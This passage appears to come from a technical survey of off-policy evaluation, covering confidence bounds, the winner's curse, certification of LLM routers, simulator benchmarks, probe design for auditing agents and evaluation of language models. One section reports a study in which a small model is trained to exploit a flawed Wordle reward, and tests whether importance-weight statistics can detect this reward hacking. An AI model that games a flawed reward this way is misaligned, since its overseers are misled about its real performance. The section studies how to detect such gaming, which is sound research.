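In the two-action example with rewards divided by 10, if $v'=0.5$ and λ = 0.5, a successful A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.65, a failed A by 0.75 and a B by 0.79. Under β's mix of outcomes, wealth grows by about 10% per record and typically reaches 20 after about 32 records, when the evaluator can rule out a mean of 0.5 at 95% confidence. If $v'$ is instead the true value of 0.85, the expected growth is zero.

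*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to logs in which β changes as it learns, and uses a model's predictions to tighten the bounds. It also covers policies whose value drifts over time and gives a confidence band for the whole CDF. Its methods do not need a limit on the weights. The paper gives the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. Most weights are 5, so a bound based on the largest, 1,000, would be needlessly wide. Even for a log of fixed size, the paper's intervals were tighter than the 2015 truncation bound in simulations. The results cover only single decisions, and β must randomize its choices, which rules out learning algorithms that always take the action with the highest score.

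### Intervals for the next outcome

A patient may care more about their own result than about the average over all patients. A *prediction interval* covers one new outcome with a stated probability. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it does not shrink to a point as the log grows, because individual outcomes still differ.

Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, build such intervals from a log of single decisions. They fit a model on one part of the log and use it to score how unusual each outcome in the other part is. They weight each score by how much more likely that outcome is under π than under β, and take the weighted 90% quantile. The interval for a new patient contains every outcome whose score is at or below that quantile.

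If the weights are exact, the interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 90%, whatever the quality of the model. If the weights are estimated, this guaranteed probability falls by half their average absolute error, so an average error of 0.1 lowers it to 85%. The 90% is an average over patients, and the interval may contain the outcome less often for a particular kind of patient. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) addresses sequences of decisions.

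These intervals can miss the risk an evaluator is looking for. In the two-action example, the set {4, 10} contains 91% of π's outcomes, so it is a correct 90% prediction set, but it leaves out the 9% of patients who get nothing.

### The winner's curse

Evaluators usually have several candidate policies, estimate the value of each on the same log and pick the one with the highest estimate. Suppose twenty policies all have a true value of 0.5, and their estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.05. The highest estimate will then be about 0.59 on average. This upward bias is the *winner's curse*, which *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes as optimisation selecting for positive errors that come from random noise.

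Confidence bounds are also less reliable when they are used to select a policy. If an evaluator tests two policies, each at an error rate of δ, and accepts whichever passes, the overall error rate can be as high as 2δ. In a simulation by Bourigault and Bourigault, a method that ignored the selection certified an unsafe policy about 10% of the time, although its stated error rate was 5%.

One remedy is to split the log, as in the policy improvement algorithm, and test only the chosen policy on data not used to choose it. On fresh data with recorded action probabilities, a bad model in a doubly robust estimate widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid. However, the test uses only part of the log. In the same simulation, splitting needed 1.4 to 1.9 times as many records as a method that used the whole log for both choosing and testing.

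The other remedy is the union bound. The evaluator computes the bound for each of $K$ candidates at an error rate of $\delta/K$, so that all the bounds, including the selected candidate's, hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bounds widen slowly as $K$ grows. At $\delta = 0.05$, going from one candidate to 100 raises the factor $\ln(2K/\delta)$ in the empirical Bernstein bound from 3.7 to 8.3, which makes the margin at most 2.2 times as wide, and only 1.5 times as wide if the variance term dominates. In the bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues, $x$ becomes $x+\ln K$. They found that choosing the policy with the highest lower bound was more reliable than choosing the one with the highest estimate. The union bound is valid only if the evaluator fixed the list of candidates without looking at the log. For a policy trained on the log, the evaluator needs to split the data or use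 a more general bound that covers every policy the training could have produced.

The evaluator can also consider a policy's chance of passing a later significance test when choosing it. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) calculate the best available trade-offs between this chance and the policy's estimated value, and leave the choice among them to the decision-maker. The 2015 search for a candidate expected to pass its safety test followed the same logic.

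### How much data a certificate needs

Bourigault and Bourigault combine selection with a limit on bad outcomes. Their operator, who wants at least 99% of requests to stay within a cost budget, now has $K$ candidate policies to choose from, for example rules that decide which language model answers a request. The procedure may return no policy at all, but it may certify an unsafe one only rarely. Their theorem gives the number of logged requests that this takes:

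$$\text{full log: order }\frac{W\,u\,\log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}\qquad\qquad\text{in-budget indicators only: order }\frac{W\,p\,\log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

The symbols are:

- $p$ is the share of requests that must stay within budget, such as 0.99, and $u=1-p$ is the share that may exceed it.
- $W$ is the largest possible importance weight.
- γ is the safety margin. The safe policy exceeds the budget on a share $u-\gamma$ of requests.
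- $K$ is the number of candidates, and δ is the permitted chance of certifying an unsafe policy.

The second expression applies when the operator has kept only the weighted indicators of requests that stayed within budget, which the previous section advised against. "Order" means that constants are omitted and that the chance of finding the safe policy, when there is one, is fixed at a value such as 90%.

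In the theorem's family of problems, each candidate always takes its own action, and β takes each of these actions with probability $1/W$. For any candidate, the weighted indicator of an over-budget request equals $W$ with probability about $u/W$ and is otherwise 0, so its second moment is about $Wu$. The corresponding second moment for an in-budget request is about $Wp$. Dividing each second moment by $\gamma^2$ and multiplying by the logarithm, which accounts for the confidence level and the search among candidates, gives the two expressions. Bourigault and Bourigault prove that each is sufficient and, up to constants, necessary.

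With $p=0.99$, γ = 0.005, $W=10$, $K=5$ and δ = 5%, the first expression gives about 18,000 requests and the second about 1.8 million. In simulations, the full-log method needed about five times the first expression to succeed 90% of the time, which would be roughly 90,000 requests here.

A count of successes is a poor substitute for a count of failures when the number of attempts is unknown, and no statistical method can recover that number from the in-budget indicators alone. In a log of 10,000 requests, β takes a given candidate's action about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. A safe candidate would have about 995 in-budget requests and an unsafe one about 985, a difference too small to detect against that variation. If the number of attempts is known to be exactly 1,000, we can compare 5 failures with 15 instead.

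The sum of the weights does reveal it, since here it equals $W$ times the number of attempts. An operator who has stored the two weight totals recommended in the previous section can therefore recover the sum $S$ of the weights of the over-budget requests and the sum $Q$ of their squares. The upper bound on the share of requests over budget is then

$$U=\frac Sn+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ell}{n}}+\frac{7W\ell}{3(n-1)},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{Q-S^2/n}{n-1},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2K|T|}{\delta}$$

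where $|T|$ is the number of budgets that the operator wants to check. The operator certifies a candidate if its $U$ is at most $u$, and may pick the most useful of those that pass. This is exactly the bound that the full log would have given, and it changes which router the operator can deploy in tests with real language models.

The certificate requires known action probabilities, a known $W$, and candidates and budgets fixed beforehand. It does not hold if the operator keeps adding data until a candidate passes. The proof that this much data is necessary assumes that the candidates really differ, so near-duplicates may need less.

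The theorem covers one decision per request. An evaluator could apply the formula for $U$ to a multi-step agent by treating each trajectory as one action, but $W$ would then be the largest trajectory weight. For the ten-step choice between A and B, with five candidates as above and one budget, the last term of $U$ alone exceeds 0.005 until the log has nearly 900,000 trajectories.

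## Experiments in simulators where the true value is known

In a simulator, an experimenter can run the target policy π as often as they like, which an off-policy evaluator cannot do. The experimenter generates a log with the behaviour policy β, computes an estimate or confidence bound without running π, and then runs π many times to find its true value. The error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. Repeating this on fresh logs gives the typical error of an estimate, or the share of logs on which a bound is wrong.

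Simulator experiments cannot show whether real logs resemble simulated ones. In a simulator, β's action probabilities are known exactly, no hidden cause affects both actions and outcomes, and π faces the same environment as β, so methods that need these conditions are tested only where they hold. Many simulators are also simple enough for a learned model to represent almost exactly, which favours direct methods. A method that works in a simulator may therefore still fail on a hospital's records, though one that fails in a simulator is unlikely to work on them.

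### Confidence bounds

Thomas and colleagues compared their truncation bound with three standard ones on the same 100,000 trajectories of Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain the speed to climb another. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. At 95% confidence, the truncation bound was 0.154 and Anderson's was 0.055. The empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703 and Hoeffding's was −5,831,000, so both were useless even with a large log. Because the comparison used a single log, it doesn't measure how often the bounds fail.

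They trained their other simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. In it, a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Visitors click on about one in 260 advertisements. A million simulated runs of each policy gave true returns of about 0.0765 for β and 0.086 for π, an improvement of 12%.

Thomas and colleagues found that two million trajectories from β, roughly a week's traffic for the site, were enough to show with 95% confidence that π was better. However, the lower bound on π's performance was only 0.077, which they thought might not justify the cost of switching. Three million more trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed π in the simulator for a million trajectories, and the bound from all six million was 0.081.

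A rough calculation suggests that evaluating π without running it takes far more data. If clicks are nearly independent, an empirical Bernstein bound on returns from π itself would pass 0.0765 after about 34,000 visitors, a sixtieth of the two million. From the million runs of π alone, the same bound would be about 0.085. Pooling those runs with the five million weighted ones therefore seems to have made the bound worse, probably because the same truncation threshold had to be used for both kinds of data.

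Hanna, Stone and Niekum measured error rates in *Bootstrapping with Models*. They ran π a million times to find its true value, then computed 95% lower bounds on 400 logs of Mountain Car at each log size. They did the same with 100 logs of CliffWorld, where a moving point steers around cliffs to a goal. Bootstrap bounds based on a learned model or on the weighted doubly robust estimator had error rates close to or below the permitted 5%, though any of the methods could exceed it with only two trajectories.

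Some of this safety came from choices that had little to do with the bootstrap. When the log had no record of an action in some state, the Mountain Car model assumed that the car stayed where it was. The car loses a point at every step, so this assumption made π look worse and kept the bound low. Hanna and his co-authors also rescaled all returns to between 0 and 1. Without this, bootstrap bounds from importance weighting were overconfident, because most weights are close to zero and pull the estimate towards zero, which is the best possible return when every reward is negative.

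The CliffWorld experiments also included a deliberately wrong model, which left out the linear terms that describe the true motion. The model-based bound quickly settled at a value that was too low. An error in that direction is harmless, but the method does not guarantee that errors will be in that direction, and a wrong model with the opposite bias would have led it to certify bad policies. The wrong model also made the weighted doubly robust bound looser than a bound that used no model, until the log became large.

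### Risk measures

Chandak and colleagues tested their CDF estimator and its confidence band on a recommender system, a gridworld, and an open-source version of an FDA-approved type 1 diabetes simulator. In the gridworld, the agent sees only part of the state, and several behaviour policies produced the log. They repeated each experiment 30 times with an error rate of 5%.

The estimates converged to the true CDF, mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR on all three problems. Bounds on the variance and CVaR needed the most data to tighten, and bounds on the median tightened with less. This fits the theory, in which CVaR magnifies errors in the lower tail.

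For the mean, the band was competitive with the truncation bound, which was designed for the mean. For the variance, the band often needed only a tenth as much data as a specialised bound. The comparison slightly favoured the band, because its bounds hold for all four measures at once, while each specialised bound had to run at an error rate of 1.25%. For Bernstein-type bounds, this lower error rate raises the data requirement by about 40%, which is far too little to explain a tenfold gap.

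The bootstrap version was even tighter, but 30 repetitions are too few to show whether it is safe. A bound that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of never failing in 30 trials, and one that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance.

Huang and colleagues (2022) tested the doubly robust CDF estimator at a horizon of 200 steps. Trajectory weights should do badly at this length, because even a β that copied a deterministic π in 90% of steps would almost never match it for all 200. The two tasks were the same kind of diabetes simulator and Cliffwalk, a grid of 48 squares where each step gives a reward of −1, falling off a cliff gives −100, and the agent has a 5% chance of slipping towards the cliff at each step. In the diabetes task, the agent picks one of six insulin doses and receives 1 while blood glucose is in the healthy range, −1 if it is too high and −2 if it is too low. In both tasks,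 β followed π part of the time and otherwise acted at random.

In both tasks, the doubly robust estimators had lower errors than all the purely weighted ones, for the whole CDF and for the risk measures computed from it. This held for diabetes even though the model was only approximate, because Huang and colleagues had to divide a continuous state into discrete cells to fit it. The Cliffwalk model could represent the grid exactly, apart from a deliberate error of one step in the horizon. With very little data, the direct method could beat all the other estimators.

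The direct method did less well at estimating risk. In Cliffwalk it accurately estimated the average of the lowest-cost outcomes, but its model had learned the high-cost end of the distribution poorly. Among the weighted estimators, adding up the weights of high-cost outcomes worked far better for CVaR than adding up the weights of low-cost outcomes and subtracting from one. Using sample variance to choose between these two estimates at each threshold was never worse than using either one throughout.

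### Benchmarks that rank policies

The tests described so far evaluate one policy at a time, but a developer often has dozens of candidates and mainly wants to know which to try. DOPE, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues published in 2021, covers this case with many policies whose true values are known. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it has two parts. One uses logs from a learning algorithm's training and evaluates policies trained on those logs. The other, meant to be closer to practice, uses logs that mix random exploration, human demonstrations and hand-written controllers.

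The benchmark scores both the order and the size of the estimates. *Rank correlation* is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. *Regret@k* is the true value of the best policy minus the highest true value among the $k$ policies with the highest estimates.

Methods that learn a model of the environment have done best on this benchmark. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes one of them, which uses energy-based transition models, as the state of the art and well ahead of five older methods: fitted Q evaluation, the doubly robust estimator, importance sampling and two methods that estimate state weights.

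However, this comparison puts importance weighting at a disadvantage. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021), which reuses the benchmark's baseline results, explains that the importance sampling method did not have β's action probabilities and had to estimate them from the log. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would compare on logs that record these probabilities.

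Voloshin isolated the effect of unknown probabilities in a gridworld where the agent sees an image instead of coordinates. When the estimators had to learn β from the log, hybrid methods, which combine a model with weights, at first did worse than direct methods because errors in the estimated probabilities made the weights inaccurate. The comparison used the smallest error in each family, so its results apply to an evaluator who already knows which method in each family to use.

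How far π is from the data matters as much as the choice of estimator. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranked policies from three training algorithms by their estimated values. For the two algorithms that keep a policy close to β, the rank correlation with the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. For the third, which does not, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks, which were simulated locomotion. Re-estimating the values after training gave better rankings than using the training algorithm's own estimates.

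A method that ranks policies well on average can still fail badly on a particular task. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) compared a new ranking method with older estimators on 12 tasks. Each older estimator had a negative rank correlation on at least one task, so it tended to rank worse policies above better ones there. The new method's correlation was never negative, but it was the highest on only five tasks.

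Regret@k also doesn't measure the risk of testing the top k policies before choosing one. Suppose five policies have true returns of 90, 80, 70, 60 and −50. One estimator's top three policies have returns of 90, 80 and 70, and another's have returns of 90, 60 and −50. Both estimators have a regret@3 of zero because both lists include the best policy, but a developer who tests the second list will run the −50 policy on real users.

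### Adding a few designed runs

If the log contains few visits to the states that matter for evaluating π, better estimators can help only to a limited extent. The alternative is to collect a little more data. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) considers an auditor who has a fixed log and can make a small number of extra runs, called *probes*, under any policy the auditor chooses.

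Their method, CAD, chooses the probe policy μ so that the log and the probes together resemble what π would do. Let $d_\beta$, $d_\mu$ and $d_\pi$ be the shares of time that each policy spends on each state-action pair, and let λ be the share of all runs that are probes. The combined data have the visit frequencies

$$q(s,a)=(1-\lambda)\,d_\beta(s,a)+\lambda\,d_\mu(s,a)$$

and CAD minimises

$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

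This is the second moment of the state weights, so dividing the number of runs by Ψ gives an effective sample size.

In the two-action example, 100 logged records from β have an effective sample size of 61. Adding 100 decisions by π raises it to 168, while adding 100 CAD probes instead raises it to 179. The probes would always pick A, because the log already contains more Bs than π would choose. The gain over running π is small because this log has good overlap.

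With many states, the probe policy must follow the environment's transitions from a starting state to reach states where data are missing. CAD therefore searches only over visit frequencies that some policy could produce, using the same conservation rule as state weighting. This problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best solution. Choosing π as the probe policy keeps Ψ at or below 1/λ, the same limit that defensive importance sampling gives, and the optimal probe does at least as well.

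In practice the auditor does not know the environment's transitions or $d_\pi$. CAD estimates both from the log, designs probes, runs them, updates the estimates and repeats. Li, Bi and Ding use three rounds. With a budget of five probes, they run one in each of the first two rounds and three in the last. The final estimate applies state weighting to all the data.

CAD was tested on a grid of 15 squares with a wall between the start and the goal. An agent that reaches the goal earns 1 for every remaining step of a 20-step run, and loses 0.01 for each step spent elsewhere. The policy β moves at random but tends to go left, so it rarely gets past the wall. The target policy π heads for the goal and has a true value of 3.016. Errors below are mean squared errors over 50 repetitions.

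With 200 logged runs and no probes, state weighting had an error of 8.0 and the doubly robust estimator 7.1, not much better than the 9.1 from always estimating zero. Per-decision weighting had an error of 1,661, which one repetition in 50 with an estimate near 290 would be enough to produce. Its error was only 9.7 with 100 logged runs, probably because those logs happened to contain no trajectory with a huge weight.

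| Probes added to 200 logged runs | Random actions | Running π | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 0.17 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 3.7 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Five designed probes cut the error from 8.0 to 0.12. Five runs of π cut it to 0.43, so most of the improvement came from having any runs that reached the goal. With five or ten probes, CAD's error was about a third of the error from running π, but this advantage was gone by 100 probes.

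The second test was LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft whose state has eight variables, some continuous and some binary. β was a trained landing policy. The target policy π copied β except near the ground, where it fired the left engine 20% of the time and so drifted sideways into states that were rare in the log. The true value, estimated from 20,000 runs of π, was about 14. CAD grouped the states into 160 cells and used learned transition models to predict where π would go.

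State weighting without probes had errors of 121, 124 and 156 with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 logged runs, so more data from β did not help. Fifty probes under π reduced the error to between 75 and 92, and fifty from CAD reduced it to between 28 and 35. An error of 28 still means a typical miss of about 5 on a true value of 14. CAD beat running π at every budget. It lost to a method without probes only once, with 5,000 logged runs and ten probes, when its error was 70 and the doubly robust estimator's was 67.

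The third test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in scenes of about nine seconds. The behaviour policy was the human driver in each recording. The target policy was a trained driving program, and the reward penalised leaving the road or overlapping another object. The program drove in a simulator called Waymax, so the "true" value is its value in simulation, not on real roads.

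Per-decision and doubly robust estimates were numerically unstable at every setting, and Li, Bi and Ding left them out of their table. The typical error of state weighting fell only from 0.040 to 0.038 when the log grew from 500 to 2,000 scenes. With 1,000 logged scenes and ten probes, the typical error was 0.031 when the probes ran π and 0.025 when CAD designed them. With 50 probes, these errors fell to 0.023 and 0.011. With 500 logged scenes and 100 probes, the error was slightly lower when the probes ran π (0.016) than when CAD designed them (0.017).

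Running π a few times is therefore a strong alternative. It needs no design, and it does clearly worse only when the budget is small or the log is long compared with the number of probes. No method in these comparisons simply averaged the returns from the runs of π and ignored the log.

The evidence for CAD is also mainly experimental. Li, Bi and Ding prove a bound on its error, but one term in the bound is divided by the square of a small constant that stabilises the weights. At the value they use for the grid, $10^{-6}$, that term alone exceeds a billion. For continuous states, their proof requires the cells to be fixed in advance, but the algorithm builds them from the same log it uses for the estimate.

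CAD also doesn't limit the cost of a probe or the damage it may do. It sends probes to places where the log has little data, some of which β may have avoided because they are dangerous. The safety limit that Chen, Liu and Zhang put on their behaviour policy would address this, but no one has yet combined the two methods in these tests.

For measuring risk, the criterion Ψ has the advantage of ignoring rewards, so CAD does not skip an action merely because it returns 0, as a design that minimises the variance of the mean would. But CAD spreads the probes according to how often π visits each state, so a disaster that π causes once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear among 50 probes. Li, Bi and Ding leave probe designs for the lower tail of returns to future work.

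## Experiments with language models whose real performance was measured

A language model is a policy whose action probabilities its operator can compute exactly. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, so the importance weight of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

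$$w(y)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})}{\beta(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})}$$

As in a simulator, an experimenter can also run the target model to find its true value.

An answer's importance weight is the product of its token ratios, so its variance can grow rapidly with length. If the ratio has a second moment of only 1.05 per token, the weight of a 200-token answer has a second moment of about 17,000, and 10,000 logged answers have an effective sample size below one. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the usual remedy in training, which is to add the token ratios instead of multiplying them. For two nearly identical models, the sum changes at the same rate as the product, so it gives usable training gradients. But the sum can't be used as an importance weight, because for two identical models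 it equals 200 over a 200-token answer, when the correct weight is 1.

So far, off-policy evaluation of language models has worked best where the experimenter replaced free text with a short list of possible actions.

### Choosing which model answers

A *router* is a rule that decides which language model answers each request. Bourigault and Bourigault tested their certification method, whose theorem appeared earlier, on RouterBench, a dataset that contains the quality and dollar cost of five models' answers to each of 36,481 prompts. Because the dataset covers every model's answer to every prompt, they could both simulate a log and calculate each router's true performance.

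One experiment used 32 candidate routers and a cost budget, both fixed on one part of the data. It drew 300 simulated logs of each size from the rest and compared two methods by how many requests each needed to certify a router 90% of the time. One method added up the weights of the requests that went over budget, and the other added up the weights of those that stayed within it.

| Share of requests that must stay within budget | Share of logged choices made uniformly at random | Requests needed, weighting over-budget outcomes | Requests needed, weighting in-budget outcomes |
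|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 95% | 100% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 95% | 20% | 8,600 | 13,700 |
| 99% | 100% | 8,600 | more than 300,000 |

Most of the logged requests needed in the third column are due to the largest possible weight, $W$. With $W=5$, 32 candidates and one budget, the last term of the earlier upper bound $U$ by itself stays above 0.05 until the log has about 1,700 requests, and above 0.01 until it has about 8,300. If the log randomises only a fifth of its choices, $W$ rises to 25, and the 95% budget also requires about 8,300 requests. The experiments needed slightly more requests in each case, so the actual outcomes added little to the number required.

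With 3,640 logged requests and the 95% budget, the over-budget method certified a router on every simulated log, and the deployed routers had a mean quality of 0.607. The in-budget method certified one on 0.3% of logs and otherwise used an uncertified reference router, so its mean quality was 0.305. A third method, which used in-budget outcomes but also tracked the average weight, reached 0.608. The in-budget method therefore did worse because it discarded the weight totals, as the theorem implies.

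Bourigault and Bourigault repeated the comparison with a limit on tokens instead of dollars. Seven configurations of open-weight models each answered 14,000 reasoning problems, for a total of 98,000 generations. To certify that 90% of requests stayed within the token budget, the best over-budget method needed 4,300 requests, while the in-budget method needed 46,200. At 95%, no in-budget method succeeded reliably even with 98,000 requests.

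One test used fresh answers. Using a log that recorded one randomly chosen model's answer per problem, the method certified that a selected router would exceed its token budget on at most 9.7% of requests, below the permitted 10%. The router then answered 2,000 new problems and exceeded the budget on 102 of them (5.1%). The bound held and, as expected, was conservative. It assumed that the new problems came from the same mixture of datasets as the logged ones.

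Each request here involves one decision among five or seven options, so no weight is a product over steps.

### Reusing preferences between answers

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) considers a log in which a model gave a ranked list of $K$ answers to each prompt and a person then ordered them by preference. It defines a model's value as the probability that its first answer is the one the person likes best.

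Ordinary importance weighting compares how likely the two models were to produce the recorded answers in the recorded order. Seven answers have 5,040 possible orders, so the weights vary a lot. But if the person's preference depends only on which answers they saw, the order carries no information. Bhargava and colleagues therefore weight the *set* of answers, $S$. Writing $\nu_\pi(S)$ for the probability that π offers that set in any order, and $a^*$ for the preferred answer, their estimate is

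$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nu_\pi(S_i)}{\nu_\beta(S_i)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a_i^*)}{\sum_{a\in S_i}\pi(a)}$$

The second factor is the probability that π would have put the preferred answer first. If the person saw every possible answer, both models offer the same set with certainty, so the ratio is 1 however different the models are.

One experiment used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt. Phi3 was the behaviour policy, and the targets were mixtures that moved step by step from Phi3 to Llama3. Weighting sets of answers gave the smallest error when $K$ was above 2, and ordinary weighting gave the largest error at every $K$. The direct method did well at $K=2$ because people's choices between the two best answers were close to even, so a constant guess of 0.5 was accurate and the weights only added noise. In separate synthetic tests with a deliberately wrong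 preference model, the direct method did worse than the weighted methods.

These weights are manageable because Bhargava and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the seven answers, which other language models had written. A real new model would write its own answers, and the test does not measure how well the method predicts people's reactions to answers outside the list. The method also needs both models' probabilities, which companies selling access to a model over the internet often do not provide, as Xiang and colleagues point out.

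### A word game with exact weights

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, covers a multi-turn task in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, has up to six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, the game marks letters green if they are in the right place and yellow if they belong elsewhere in the word. The model must choose each guess from a list of 156 words, so the author could compute every action probability exactly.

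The behaviour policy was a version of the model that the author had trained to solve the game, with a random word substituted 15% of the time. This gives every word a probability of at least about 0.001, which limits the ratio to about 1,000 for one guess and the weight to about $10^{18}$ over six guesses.

The post is mainly about *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured score while doing worse at the real task. The measured score comes from a deliberately flawed formula that values yellow letters above green ones, while the true score rewards solving the game in few guesses. Seven attempts to produce a reward-hacking policy through reinforcement learning failed, so the model was trained to imitate a scripted player that collects yellow letters. The weighted estimator then estimated each policy's flawed score from 2,000 logged games, and running the policy gave the actual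 value.

| Target policy | Flawed score when run | Estimate from the log | Effective sample size, as a share of 2,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign variant | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 |
| Trained on the flawed score, but did not exploit it | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 |
| Degraded player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 |
| Benign improver | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 |
| Mild exploiter | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 |
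| Exploiter that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 |
| Exploiter that solves few games | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 |

The author decided in advance to trust an estimate only if the effective sample size was at least 5% of the log. The three estimates that met this condition were within about 0.015 of the true score. Of the four that did not, two were exactly right and one was wrong by 0.12. A share of 0.00 means fewer than ten games' worth of data, and the log doesn't show which of these estimates are accurate by luck. The per-decision estimator was much worse for the two strong exploiters. It gave 0.194 and 0.250 when the true scores were about 0.52, as happens when the log lacks the rare games with large weights.

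Low overlap showed that a policy had changed a lot, but not whether the change was misconduct. The author first thought that a collapse in effective sample size might reveal reward hacking, because all three exploiters had 0.00. But the benign improver, which played much better than the behaviour policy by both scores, had only 0.03. The degraded player had 0.12, so low overlap did not identify bad policies either.

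In a fairer comparison, the author lowered the benign variant's sampling temperature, making it favour its most likely words more strongly, until its importance weights varied about as much as those of the exploiter that solves more games. None of the six statistics computed from the weights met the author's test for being specific to hacking.

Another statistic that looked more promising was the share of a policy's guesses that the behaviour policy would almost never have made except by random exploration. This share was at most 5% for the benign policies, 12% for the degraded one and 15% to 16% for the exploiters. However, it was also 12% for a policy that raised the flawed score without lowering the true one, so the statistic may detect unfamiliar behaviour more than harm.

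Perfect overlap would not have solved the underlying problem, which is the flawed reward. The exploiter that solves more games has an estimated score of 0.507 under that reward, against about 0.396 for the behaviour policy. The estimate is nearly right, but an evaluator who trusted it would deploy the exploiter. The share of games solved would also mislead, because it rose from 58% to 64.5% while the true score fell from 0.256 to 0.207.

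The study used one model, one logging policy, one flawed score and one random seed. Its exploiters imitated a script, and reward hacking that emerges during training might stay closer to familiar words. The author did not build an exploiter that uses only plausible guesses, or a good player with unusual preferences, and either could be an exception to the pattern. The study also left out doubly robust and model-based estimators, and its results do not show how the weights behave with an open vocabulary or more than six turns.

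### Agents that act through text

Agents that browse websites or edit code have many possible actions and long horizons. A common shortcut is to replay logs. To predict what would happen if an agent switched to another model partway through a task, an evaluator looks up the second model's own recorded result on that task.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this shortcut on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The experiment restarted recorded runs 30% or 70% of the way through, in a rebuilt environment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Only 3% to 8% of the later recorded states still applied after an early switch.

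The lookup predicted 97% to 100% of final outcomes correctly, but only because nearly every run failed. It missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two others that did not happen. The models were small and solved at most 3% of tasks, so the evidence about actions is much stronger than the evidence about outcomes.

Gonuguntla did not try importance weighting, and gives two reasons to expect trouble with it. The ratios would be multiplied over 50 steps, and one model gives a vanishingly small probability to another's exact text. The logging setup adds a third reason, because the models ran at temperature 0, meaning that they always picked the likeliest token. Such a policy has practically no chance of doing what a different model would do, so overlap fails outright. Even with identical settings and an identical starting point, the smaller model departed from its own recorded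 run in 90% to 96% of restarts, probably because of how the software batches and rounds its calculations.

Liu and colleagues avoid importance weights by letting the new agent act inside a learned simulator called ADWM. ADWM compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a list of 64 numbers. A *diffusion model*, which generates data by removing noise from a random starting point, then produces the next observation all at once instead of token by token.

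The simulator also favours observations that would make the target policy likely to take actions like those in the log. This is hard to justify as evaluation, because in a real environment the next page depends on the history and the action, not on which policy chose the action. Suppose two pages are equally likely, and the target policy gives the logged next action a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other. At full strength, the simulator would show the first page 75% of the time. The correction would be valid if it also divided by β's probabilities, but Liu and colleagues treat those as unknown and drop them.

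ADWM was tested on four tasks: answering questions by looking up documents (HotpotQA), science experiments in text (ScienceWorld), household chores in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Each agent had five versions, with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Across six comparisons, one of which pooled two agents, the rank correlation between ADWM's ranking of the five versions and the ranking from real runs averaged 0.82. Among older methods, the weighted estimator did best, with an average of 0.48. The doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15 and the full-trajectory estimator −0.61.

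The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that acts randomly more often nearly always does worse. The last column of the table below comes from ranking the five versions by their share of random actions, without using any log.

| Agent's task | True score, 0% and 100% random | ADWM's estimate, 0% and 100% random | Rank correlation, ADWM | Rank correlation, share of random actions |
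|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 and 0.065 | 0.508 and 0.364 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 and 0.016 | 0.589 and 0.478 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.153 and 0.000 | 0.554 and 0.541 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.250 and 0.000 | 0.792 and 0.778 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.073 and 0.032 | 0.484 and 0.458 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

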